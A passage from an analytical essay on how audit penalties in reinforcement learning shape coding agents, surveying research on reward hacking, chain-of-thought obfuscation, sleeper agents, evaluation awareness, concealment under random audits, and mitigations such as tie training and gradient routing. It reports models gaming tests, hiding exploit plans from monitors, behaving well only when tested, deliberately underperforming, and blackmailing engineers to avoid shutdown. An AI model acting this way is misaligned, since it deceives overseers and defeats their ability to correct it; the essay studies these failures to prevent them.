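At twice Becker's threshold, the two exploits have to be almost identical to the network before a penalty on one reduces the other. At ten times the threshold, a slight resemblance is enough. This gives a developer a reason to set the penalty far above the level that would deter the caught exploit alone. (The calculation leaves out the baseline and assumes that the algorithm preserves the penalty's full size, which normalised group-relative training does not.)

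The same table applies to honest successes, because they also earn 1. With a penalty of 999, a type of correct patch that is as common as overwritten tests also becomes less likely if its similarity to them is more than 0.11. Patches that legitimately change a test file could easily meet that condition. A heavier penalty therefore discourages exploits that resemble the caught one less closely, but it also discourages more honest work, and changing the size of the penalty can't separate the two.

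The projection was designed for this problem, but it is harder to use when audits are rare. Moya and colleagues warn that weighting each caught exploit more heavily to make up for the missed ones can make the estimate so noisy that a single correction pushes in the wrong direction. Their guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of exploit that auditors never identify, because weighting can't represent them.

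A developer can estimate the similarities in advance by collecting examples of known exploits and honest work, then comparing the average gradient of each group. This would show whether a penalty on overwritten tests is likely to reduce hard-coding, and whether it would also discourage honest changes to tests. The developer would have to repeat the comparison during training, because the gradients change along with the policy. The method also requires examples of every exploit of interest, so it cannot cover exploits that nobody has discovered.

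## Can the penalty teach a model to hide exploits or avoid them only when checked?

Auditors penalise only the exploits they catch, so the model could learn either of two rules from the same penalties. One is "do not exploit". The other is "do not get penalised", which permits any exploit that auditors would not check or would not recognise. Both rules forbid every penalised output, but a model following the second earns more reward because it can still use the exploits that auditors miss.

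The problem is older than language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviors earned the same reward in training, so only a level with the coin somewhere else could show which one the agent had learned.

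### Audits that follow a pattern

Suppose the developer audits 1% of tickets with a penalty of 200, but the auditors check only payments tickets. Payments make up a tenth of the tickets, so auditors check 10% of those and none of the others. The table gives average returns on tickets the agent cannot solve, where an honest failure earns 0.

| | Random audits | Audits only on payments |
|---|---|---|
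| Exploit on a payments ticket | −1.01 | −19.1 |
| Exploit on any other ticket | −1.01 | +1 |
| Exploit on every ticket | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Exploit on every ticket except payments | −0.91 | +0.90 |

Becker's arithmetic gives the same result for both schemes if the agent exploits everywhere. But under the second scheme the agent does best by cheating on everything except payments, and it is never penalized for doing so. More penalties would not help, because payments really do predict the penalty and every further caught exploit strengthens the association. An accidental feature such as Rust would drop out as caught exploits accumulate, because some of them lack it.

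Audits can also miss a kind of exploit rather than a kind of ticket. Wang and colleagues trained policies with this sort of blind spot, using two reward models that could not verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and the other to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers then asked the trained policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Policies trained on the first reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on the second invented details in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

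Both reward models also failed to detect when the agent followed a user's wrong suggestion, but neither rewarded it more for doing so, and the behaviour barely changed in training. Undetected faults therefore seem to matter most where they earn more reward than honest work. When the agent can't solve a ticket, for example, an undetected exploit earns 1 and admitting failure earns 0.

### Penalties on stated intent

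Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. A model may state its plan there, which can reveal an exploit that is hard to find in the finished work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but that researchers worry such monitoring may be fragile to changes in training.

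An obvious next step is to penalise the plan in the model's reasoning as well as the exploit. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). A second language model read the reasoning of a model training on coding tasks, and its verdict counted towards the reward. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still exploited at a significant rate but stopped stating its intent, so the monitor missed many exploits it would have caught before.

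The penalty in that experiment depended on the wording of the reasoning, which the policy could change without changing its behaviour, so avoiding the penalty was easier than avoiding exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues more generally that once a monitor's verdict enters the reward, the reward is the combined output of the test, the reward model and the monitor, and training maximises that combination, including its errors. The essay doubts that picturing the policy as an adversary of the monitor helps much, and treats the problem as the old one of an imperfect reward, with one more component.

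Baker and colleagues checked the reasoning often, so their experiment gives little evidence about how quickly a rare penalty would have the same effect. Fewer penalties give training less opportunity to change the wording of the reasoning. They also mean that training rewards more exploits, along with the reasoning that preceded them, even when that reasoning states the plan.

### Penalties on the output alone

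If a developer instead hides the reasoning from the auditors and has them judge only the patch, a penalty for the patch still lowers the probability of the reasoning on ticket 17, because the training algorithm gives both the same advantage.

The penalty may not push equally against every token, because it hardly changes the probability of tokens the model was nearly certain to produce. If an agent almost always overwrites the tests when stuck but mentions the plan only half the time, the penalty discourages mentioning the plan much more than overwriting the tests.

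A second effect appears even when the pushes cancel correctly on average. An agent stuck on a ticket might mention the exploit in its reasoning half the time, then exploit in 80% of cases when it does and 20% when it doesn't. With a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 200, each exploit returns −1.01 on average. The average return is therefore −0.81 when the agent mentions the exploit and −0.20 when it doesn't, so training makes mentions rarer. The table shows the result if mentions fall to 10% and the agent otherwise behaves as before.

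| Share of stuck tickets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the exploit | 50% | 10% |
| Agent exploits | 50% | 26% |
| Agent exploits after mentioning it | 40% | 8% |
| Agent exploits without mentioning it | 10% | 18% |

The agent exploits about half as often, which is progress, but a reader of its reasoning can now spot 31% of the exploits, down from 80%. The penalties would probably also make exploits rarer after each kind of reasoning. If they halved the exploit rate after each kind, the rate of unmentioned exploits would end at 9%, about where it started, and a reader could still spot 31% of all exploits.

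*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, late 2025) describes two ways that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less informative. Later text depends on earlier text, so safe-looking reasoning tends to precede safe-looking outputs, and the reward reinforces both. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also carry that style into its reasoning, even though no grader reads it. Experiments in the paper showed that the reasoning can become less informative in this way, and that separating reasoning from outputs during training reduces the effect.

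This problem is milder than the one Baker and colleagues found. When graders see only the output, an agent that overwrites the tests gets the same penalty whether it states its plan or hides it, so hiding the plan is not directly rewarded. Hiding becomes more common only because the algorithm penalizes everything that came before the exploit, and because mentions of the plan are correlated with exploits.

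### Rewarding only honest outputs

The same uniform credit applies to positive rewards. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) showed that a model can learn to exploit from examples that contain no exploits. Each task was a simple programming problem with one incorrect test case. To pass every test, a solution had to treat that case specially, which counted as an exploit.

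They first instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for incorrect ones. The model exploited the tests in 28% of its responses. They then took ten attempts at each problem, kept honest ones and used a language-model judge to remove any remaining exploits. They also searched the reasoning for suspicious words and read the doubtful cases, which revealed two or three exploits the judge had missed. Finally, they trained the model on the remaining 146 examples with the instruction removed, and tested it on new problems from the same set.

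The trained model used exploits significantly more often than the original, probably because of the reasoning in the honest examples it was trained on. Of these examples, 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. Training on an example raises the probability of all its tokens, so it reinforced this attention to the tests along with the honest answers. In the control condition, which kept the instruction in place during training, the same examples made exploits rarer.

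*Subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a closely related model even when the text seems unrelated to the trait, may also contribute to the effect but can't explain all of it. If it did, the effect should disappear when a different model trains on the same examples. But every model exploited more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Compared with before training, GPT-4o also exploited more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which exploited often to begin with, exploited less.

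Commenters on the essay raised several objections. One was that filtering might have left mainly problems where cheating was difficult, so the model saw a lot of talk about tests but had little chance to act on it. Taking the best of ten attempts reduces this bias but may not remove it. Others asked for a version trained on the answers without the reasoning, which Azarbal agreed would be valuable. Another commenter noted that training almost certainly makes a written line of reasoning more likely to recur, but that it is less clear whether it also strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text, since the update makes whichever change most easily raises the probability of those tokens.

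Azarbal and colleagues do not think their procedure explains why leading models exploit today, and they tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. The procedure also differs from audits during reinforcement learning, where the policy normally writes and learns from a response under the same prompt. The control condition also kept the prompt the same, and exploiting fell. The warning applies more directly if something in the training environment, such as an instruction to make the tests pass at all costs, steers the reasoning towards exploits and is missing later.

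Still, an accurate verdict on the output doesn't fully determine what the policy learns. An auditor may correctly find the patch on ticket 18 honest even though the agent spent half its reasoning on whether to overwrite the tests. The full reward then makes the agent more likely to reason that way on ticket 19.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Companies that train the largest models generally try to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its reward, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. But OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders, the language models that score transcripts, had seen the reasoning in part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence on whether this had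 damaged monitoring.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the chains of thought in a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

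When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) restated that keeping models' reasoning useful to monitors is a core goal of its research. The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes avoid detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary text.

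This can't yet be attributed to penalties, because OpenAI was still investigating the cause. Astra is a more capable model, and capability alone might improve its control of its reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm over the model's reported use of looped Transformers, a change to the network's design. But the experts Fortune quoted worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until no human could read a model's reasoning, and not necessarily that it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

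Astra's behaviour apparently improved at the same time. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It also did better in OpenAI's other tests at staying within the scope it had been given. Some of the drop in incriminating reasoning could therefore reflect less misbehaviour. But if the flagging system relied partly on the reasoning, the drop in flags could partly reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment that go beyond reading its reasoning.

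### Staying just below an audit threshold

Economists detect responses to a threshold in a rule by looking for *bunching*, an excess of people or firms just to one side of it. If a tax rate rises at a certain income, some taxpayers report incomes just below that point. Firms likewise gather just below the size at which they face stricter enforcement. Wang and colleagues adapted this test to their audit experiments.

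Their targeted audits depended on the gap between two reward models' scores, neither of which the policy saw. But responses with a gap just above the threshold received the reliable model's score and possibly a penalty, while those just below it kept their inflated reward, so the updates could still favour gaps below the threshold.

They sorted the gaps between the two scores for every training response after step 100 into narrow bins. They fitted a smooth curve to the bins outside a small window just below the threshold and used it to predict how many responses the window should contain. The *excess mass* is the number of responses in the window beyond that prediction, divided by the prediction. If the curve predicts 10,000 responses and the window holds 10,370, the excess is 3.7%.

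| Audits | Excess just below the threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3.7% | 0.1% to 7.5% |
| Random | 0.1% | −1.1% to 1.3% |
| Difference | 3.6% | −0.2% to 7.6% |

Random audits served as a placebo because they have no threshold to avoid. The difference is in the predicted direction, but its interval includes zero, so it is only weak evidence that the policy learned to stay below the threshold.

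Any avoidance was also local. The targeted audits exceeded their planned rate because training widened the disagreement between the two reward models, whereas a policy that had learned to evade the rule in general would have triggered fewer audits over time. A larger model trained for longer might find the threshold more precisely, but no comparable measurement exists for such a model.

### Recognising a test

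Bunching requires the policy to respond to a property of its own output. The policy could also respond to signs in the task that a check is coming and game only where an audit is unlikely, as in the fourth lesson from ticket 17.

In an extreme case, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, then applied standard safety training (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). One method, adversarial training, searched for prompts that produced the misbehaviour without the cue and penalised it there. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared, and the training seemed to make them better at telling the two situations apart.

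The result follows from the safety training data, which never included the cue, so "never misbehave" and "misbehave only with the cue" earned identical rewards. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether such a rule would arise on its own, because the experimenters deliberately installed it, whereas an agent under rare audits would have to learn it from a few penalties. The models are also several generations old. But the experiment shows that penalising every failure found in testing doesn't necessarily remove a behaviour that testing doesn't trigger.

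A different kind of training has produced restraint that carries over to unfamiliar situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a task requires. In a large collection of tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

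The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. When Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, the rate of covert actions fell, and it rose when they made the models less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests. OpenAI has since written that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

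If a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those, a measured exploit rate of r implies a rate of about r/(1 − a) when it does not suspect a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Rate when unaware, if tests measure 0.4% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

Only in the last row would o3 do no better than its measured rate before training, and that comparison favours the sceptic's view, because the untrained model presumably recognised some tests too. The calculation also gives an upper limit, since awareness lowered covert actions without necessarily eliminating them. On these figures, most of the improvement probably reflects real restraint.

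Developers would like to estimate a directly by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test. That count depends on the reasoning being informative, and the earlier experiments suggest that penalties can reduce what a model writes down. If a developer penalised signs of evaluation awareness, a falling count could mean that the model recognised fewer tests or only that it mentioned them less. It is safer to compare what the agent does on tickets with and without an audit cue, as in the eight-version test.

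### Random audits and agents that can conceal

Random audits remove the pattern that all of these failures depend on. The auditors choose tickets at random after the agent finishes, so nothing in the prompt or the output can predict which ones they will open. An exploit on a payments ticket then has the same average return as an exploit on any other ticket, so a rule such as "cheat outside payments" has no advantage in the long run.

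An unpredictable audit still has to be frequent or severe enough to outweigh the gain from the exploit, and the random audits in Li and colleagues' main LeetCode runs were not. When the expected fine was the same, Wang and colleagues got better policies from frequent, mild audits than from rare, severe ones.

Random auditing also doesn't help when auditors examine an exploit and fail to recognise it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) is an economic analysis of the conditions under which random checks deter an agent that can hide what it has done. Wang and colleagues cite it for the point that agents have an incentive to stay just below the threshold of a rule they can anticipate.

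Becker's arithmetic changes when a model can conceal its exploits. Suppose an open exploit earns 1 and a concealed one earns 0.8, because hiding an exploit takes effort and sometimes makes the output fail the basic check. Auditors check a random 1% of outputs. Among those, they recognise every open exploit but only a tenth of the concealed ones. A recognised exploit loses its reward and receives the penalty F.

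| Penalty F | Open exploit | Concealed exploit | Honest failure | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0 | Open exploit |
| 99 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | Concealed exploit |
| 200 | −1.01 | 0.60 | 0 | Concealed exploit |
| 999 | −9 | −0.20 | 0 | Honest failure |

When the penalty is between about 21 and 799, the agent gets the highest expected reward by hiding its exploits. A developer who doubles Becker's threshold to be safe would set a penalty in the middle of this range, and would then catch fewer exploits while the agent kept cheating. Penalties above 799 restore the incentive for honesty, but they also discourage honest work that resembles an exploit.

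Better audits are a cheaper remedy. If auditors recognise half of the concealed exploits instead of a tenth, the required penalty falls from 799 to 159. If they recognise none, no penalty is large enough, however often they look. (The table describes incentives. A policy can only learn to conceal if it happens to produce a concealed exploit and keeps the reward for it, which rare audits make likely once such exploits occur at all.)

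*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, which presents an economic model of an agent that may be misaligned, is more optimistic about the effects of uncertainty. The person in charge hides from the agent whether a task is real or a test. Misaligned agents then sometimes reveal their misalignment, because they would lose too much by treating every task as a test. The uncertainty can also push them to behave as the person in charge would prefer. The argument requires that the agent cannot tell tests from real tasks.

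Random audits in training guarantee this only for training tasks. Customers' projects look different from training tasks, and audits in training would never catch a model that had learned to exploit only when it saw that difference. Safety training on chat prompts left misbehaviour in agentic work, which suggests that the gap between settings can matter even without deliberate concealment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole trajectories.

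Developers can narrow the gap by running some of their random audits on real work. They would need customers' permission to inspect it, and a penalty for an exploit found there could affect only a later round of training.

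## Which training choices make the intended lesson easier to learn?

Frequent, mild audits and penalties confined to the audited ticket give the policy a cleaner signal, but the signal still doesn't show which property of ticket 17 was penalized. Developers can supply that information by changing which outputs count as offences, which outputs the algorithm compares, what text accompanies a penalty, or which parameters an update affects.

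### Counting attempts as well as successes

Suppose the agent overwrites a test file again on ticket 22, but a second test file that it left alone still fails. The quick check gives a reward of 0, the same as for an honest failure. If auditors look only at work that passed, they won't penalize this attempt. The penalties then apply only to exploits that worked, although the developer wanted them to distinguish all exploiting from honest work.

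*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attempted and successful exploits differ. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on programming problems for up to three turns, with test results after each. In one version it could edit the test file, and in the other the tests were read-only. A language-model judge flagged any shortcut in the final files, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, even if it had not worked. A second label marked only successful exploits, where the visible tests passed and hidden tests failed.

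On new problems with editable tests, 2,478 of 15,200 trajectories contained a shortcut, but only 333 contained a successful exploit. Random audits that count attempts would therefore penalise about 16% of the trajectories they check, instead of 2%, which matters when audits are scarce. With read-only tests the rates were closer, at 22% for shortcuts and 17% for successful exploits.

Jiang and colleagues then trained several automatic detectors on each kind of label. They measured how often each detector scored a shortcut higher than work without one on the same problem. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. With editable tests, detectors trained on attempts ranked the shortcut higher in 95% to 99.8% of comparisons. Detectors trained on successes did so in only 13% to 65%, and most were worse than guessing, presumably because their training data labeled failed shortcuts as innocent work.

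A detector trained on attempts also supplied a penalty for reinforcement learning. It scored each trajectory from 0 to 1 based on the model's internal activity. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the score times a penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
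| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

At a weight of 0.5, a shortcut that passes still earns about 0.5 against 0 for an honest failure, so the penalty fails to discourage cheating. At a weight of 1, the two earn about the same, and cheating reached 0% only after training ran to about three times its original length. The detector scored every trajectory, so these results apply to frequent penalties. The instructions told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", which accounts for much of the cheating in the first row.

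Jiang and colleagues didn't train a policy against a detector built from successes alone, so the table shows that penalizing attempts works, but not how much worse that narrower detector would have been. I expect a clear difference where attempts often fail, because a failed attempt that isn't penalized leaves the habit in place for the next ticket.

The main drawback of labeling attempts is that auditors have to review failed work too. They also have to judge intent to some degree, since changing a test file is a shortcut only if the ticket didn't call for the change. But attempt labels do cover an agent that overwrites the tests on a ticket it has solved.

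### Comparisons that isolate the offence

A policy that learns to avoid Rust or terse reports has not seen comparisons that separate those features from the exploit. After catching an exploit, the developer can sample several new attempts at the same ticket and audit them all. Every attempt then concerns payments and Rust, so neither can explain why one attempt scores −1 and another scores 1. The policy could still learn to avoid short reports if the exploiting attempts tend to have them.

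The developer first has to find out which features the policy has picked up. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected answers to the same prompts from a model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a scoring network to recognise the later model's answers, then split its score into contributions from many separate features. They flagged a feature as suspect if its contribution on known exploits was more than two standard deviations above normal. They tested four repairs, one of which subtracts the suspect features from the reward. They report identifying the features with more than 90% precision and keeping the model's abilities within 3% of their original level. The method needs a small set of known exploits, which audits could provide.

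Once the developer knows which surface feature is influencing the policy, tie training can weaken that influence. A *tie* is a pair of responses to one request that are equally good but differ in a surface feature. The developer adds ties to the data for direct preference optimization and chooses the preferred response in each at random. If the policy favours long reports, a label preferring the terse one causes a larger update than the opposite label, because it goes against the policy's current preference. On average, the ties move the policy back towards indifference.

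For two equally good responses whose scores differ by m, Moya and colleagues show that the average push is proportional to ½ tanh(m/2). This expression is 0 when the policy gives neither response an advantage, 0.23 when m is 1, and at most 0.5. Quality does not affect the result because it is the same for both responses.

The earlier example with two features shows the effect. Ordinary preference data gave quality a weight of 0.42 and length a weight of 0.27. With t ties for every ordinary pair, and lengths that differ as much in the ties as in the pairs, only the second equation changes:

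0.3 θ_q + (1 + t) θ_s = 0.4.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The ties reduce the weight on length, and part of the credit that length had received goes back to quality.

Four ties for every pair would add a lot of training data, so Moya and colleagues looked for a way to use fewer. They ranked ties by the size of m, which only requires running the model on each response, and trained on the highest-ranked ones. In the hotel task, when the misleading correlations were reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In the emoji task the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%, so a strong surface habit partly persisted even with the better selection.

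Ties would have no effect in group-relative training, because two responses with equal rewards get equal advantages, so the developer would have to add a separate preference-training step to use them. Preference optimization measures scores relative to an older copy of the model. If that copy predates the penalty, the ties should undo an accidental shift towards long reports. Moya and colleagues have not tried this use.

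Tie training also requires someone who can judge whether two responses are equally good. For example, a terse report that omits a necessary warning isn't as good as a longer one that includes it. In a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader asked what happens if the developer can only judge which responses look equally good on careful inspection. The reply was that tie training can't improve on that judgement, but it would still reduce reliance on features that look good only at a glance.

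### Revising penalties as new habits appear

Better comparisons address habits the developer already knows about. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) built Dynalize, a system that looks for new habits during training. They trained a Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling patients and writing stories, two tasks that no program can check. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the main score.

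Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent responses, with notes on which ones training was reinforcing. It described any undesirable habit that the reward model seemed to favour, and the system added at most one new penalty at a time. A smaller model then checked every response against the current list, and each match carried a penalty of 0.5. The system removed a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggered it.

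Without evolving penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's score kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks fell. Late in training, the average counselling benchmark score was 3.84 with evolving penalties and 3.39 without them. For stories, the averages were 60.8 and 56.0. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the main counselling benchmark, but a different judge, Kimi-K3, found a gap of the same size.

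The gains also held when one score covered a conversation with up to four replies from the policy, though such a conversation is still far shorter than 40 tickets.

Baldo and colleagues also used the discovered habits to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair contained a good response with none of the listed habits and a response to the same prompt with at least one. A policy trained on the repaired reward model exploited it again, mostly through different habits. Contrast pairs can correct a known error, but the policy can still learn to exploit others.

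In their work on adversarial auditing, Beigi and colleagues also got better results by intervening during training than by repairing the reward model in advance. Their auditor estimated how likely each response was to be genuine, and less likely responses had their reward reduced more. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 56.9% of coding responses gamed the tests after ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on known exploits lowered this to 32.3%, and using the auditor lowered it to 18.4%. Both rates were still well above the 3.8% measured before reinforcement learning.

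Dynalize suggests using rare audits to find exploits and automated rules to deter them. An engineer who finds overwritten tests on ticket 17 can write a rule, and a program can then apply it to all the other tickets, with a mild penalty and little noise. However, the policy then trains against the rule. When Jiang and colleagues penalized a model using a simple word-based detector, the model largely stopped writing comments in its code. The detector then missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. A detector that read the model's internal activity, and was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

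### Stating why the output was wrong

A heavier penalty adds no information about its cause. In the example with 50 incidental features, the policy needed about six penalties before the average number of remaining false explanations fell below one. A sentence saying that the patch replaced the tests meant to reveal the fault would rule out all the false explanations, if the policy can use it.

The best recent evidence on explanations comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which started from an earlier finding that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's usual alignment training, based largely on chat, was not enough to prevent this. A scaled-down version of that training barely lowered the rate in a smaller model, and the improvement stopped early in training.

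Anthropic then trained on examples of a model resisting similar temptations, and concluded that teaching the reasons mattered more than teaching the actions. A news summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22% to 3% when the training responses included ethical deliberation, but only to 15% when the same responses left it out.

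The restraint also carried over to unfamiliar situations. According to the same summary, training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. *Teaching Claude why* also reports that documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about a well-behaved AI, cut misbehaviour more than threefold, although they were unrelated to the test scenario. Deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written principles, also generalised to unfamiliar situations, though the models may have recognised some of these as tests.

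None of these experiments compared an explanation with a bare penalty for the same exploit. Anthropic's dilemmas didn't reward the model for misbehaving, whereas an uncaught exploit on a ticket keeps earning 1. In the experiments with larger coding models, a strongly worded instruction against exploiting lost its effect because exploits kept earning reward. An explanation may make the first penalties much more informative, but the rewards still have to favour honest work afterwards.

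What a model has already read can also change what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents discussing the principles they should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. If penalties work similarly, documents explaining why an agent should not tamper with tests could make it more likely to learn "do not game the check" than "do not touch test files".

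*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives reason to doubt that synthetic documents can change how a model generalises from later training. It used them to teach a model that exploiting a reward was compatible with good behaviour, in an attempt to limit the damage that learning exploits later would do to its conduct elsewhere. The model professed this belief under direct questioning, adversarial prompts and debate, but the documents did not prevent wider misalignment when it learned to exploit.

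### Permitting the exploit during training

The same paper had more success with inoculation prompting, which puts a similar message in the training prompt and leaves it out after release. Training still rewards the exploit, and the aim is for the model to associate it with permission instead of misconduct. Inoculated models in *Shallow Beliefs* scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to exploit.

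This helps when audits are rare because it acts on the exploits that nobody catches. Suppose an agent exploits 5% of the time under its ordinary prompt, and unaudited training would continue until it exploits 99% of the time under whatever prompt it trains with. If the training prompt already makes exploits common, training changes the model less before it reaches 99%. The table assumes that the prompt and training have additive effects on the exploit's score.

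| Exploit rate when training starts | Rise in score needed to reach 99% | Rate under the ordinary prompt if the whole rise carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no permission) | 7.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 84% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 37% |
| 99% | 0 | 5% |

A strong permission works better than a weak one, but the model can still learn the exploit itself at anything short of 99%. The last column shows the worst case. If training ties the exploit entirely to the permission, the rate returns to 5% in every row with a permission.

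Experimental results fall between these extremes. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried several permissive prompts on the Countdown-Code puzzles, and even the best reduced exploits without eliminating them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with penalties in a coding task and in medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery, and its results varied between runs.

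The most serious objection to inoculation prompting is that the bad behaviour remains and a cue can trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on three kinds of bad examples, such as insecure code, with an inoculation prompt that made the examples acceptable. The models behaved well in ordinary tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form could also trigger the misbehaviour, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs and including written reasoning each weakened the effect, but neither removed it.

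The same paper gives a reason not to rely on a large amount of honest work to dilute the exploits. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples. An agent trained mostly on honest tickets could similarly look sound except on tickets that resemble its uncaught exploits.

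*Recontextualisation* changes the prompt only for the update. The policy writes its response under the ordinary prompt, and the algorithm then updates it as though the prompt had permitted the exploit. Because the agent never acts under a prompt that permits cheating, it should still produce some honest attempts for training to reward. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse, removing such an instruction before training, which made exploits more common. Ward and colleagues describe recontextualisation but didn't test it. Its updates are probably less reliable, because text written under one prompt can be improbable under the other.

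### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues proposed GRAFT as an alternative to penalties. It uses *gradient routing* to control which parameters an update can change.

1. Add two small sets of new parameters to each layer of a trained model and freeze the original ones. One set is for keeping and the other for discarding.
2. Let the policy work with both sets switched on, and leave the reward unchanged, even for exploits.
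3. If a monitor flags a trajectory, apply its update only to the disposable set, at double strength. Otherwise, update both sets.
4. Meanwhile, train the set to be kept, on its own, on a similar task with no loophole.
5. Delete the disposable set after training.

The monitor's verdict never enters the reward, so evading the monitor earns nothing extra.

In the Countdown-Code experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only one, replacing the test with one that always passes. Ordinary penalties eliminated that trick, but the model then removed a constraint from the test instead in about 26% of its responses. The monitor missed this, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. The outcome was similar for every penalty size tested.

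With GRAFT, the model exploited in up to 38% of responses while both sets were switched on. After Ward and colleagues deleted the disposable set, exploits of every kind fell to nearly zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning when tested on a version of the task that left no way to cheat. The routing mattered, because exploits remained at about 22% when the algorithm updated both sets on everything and then deleted one.

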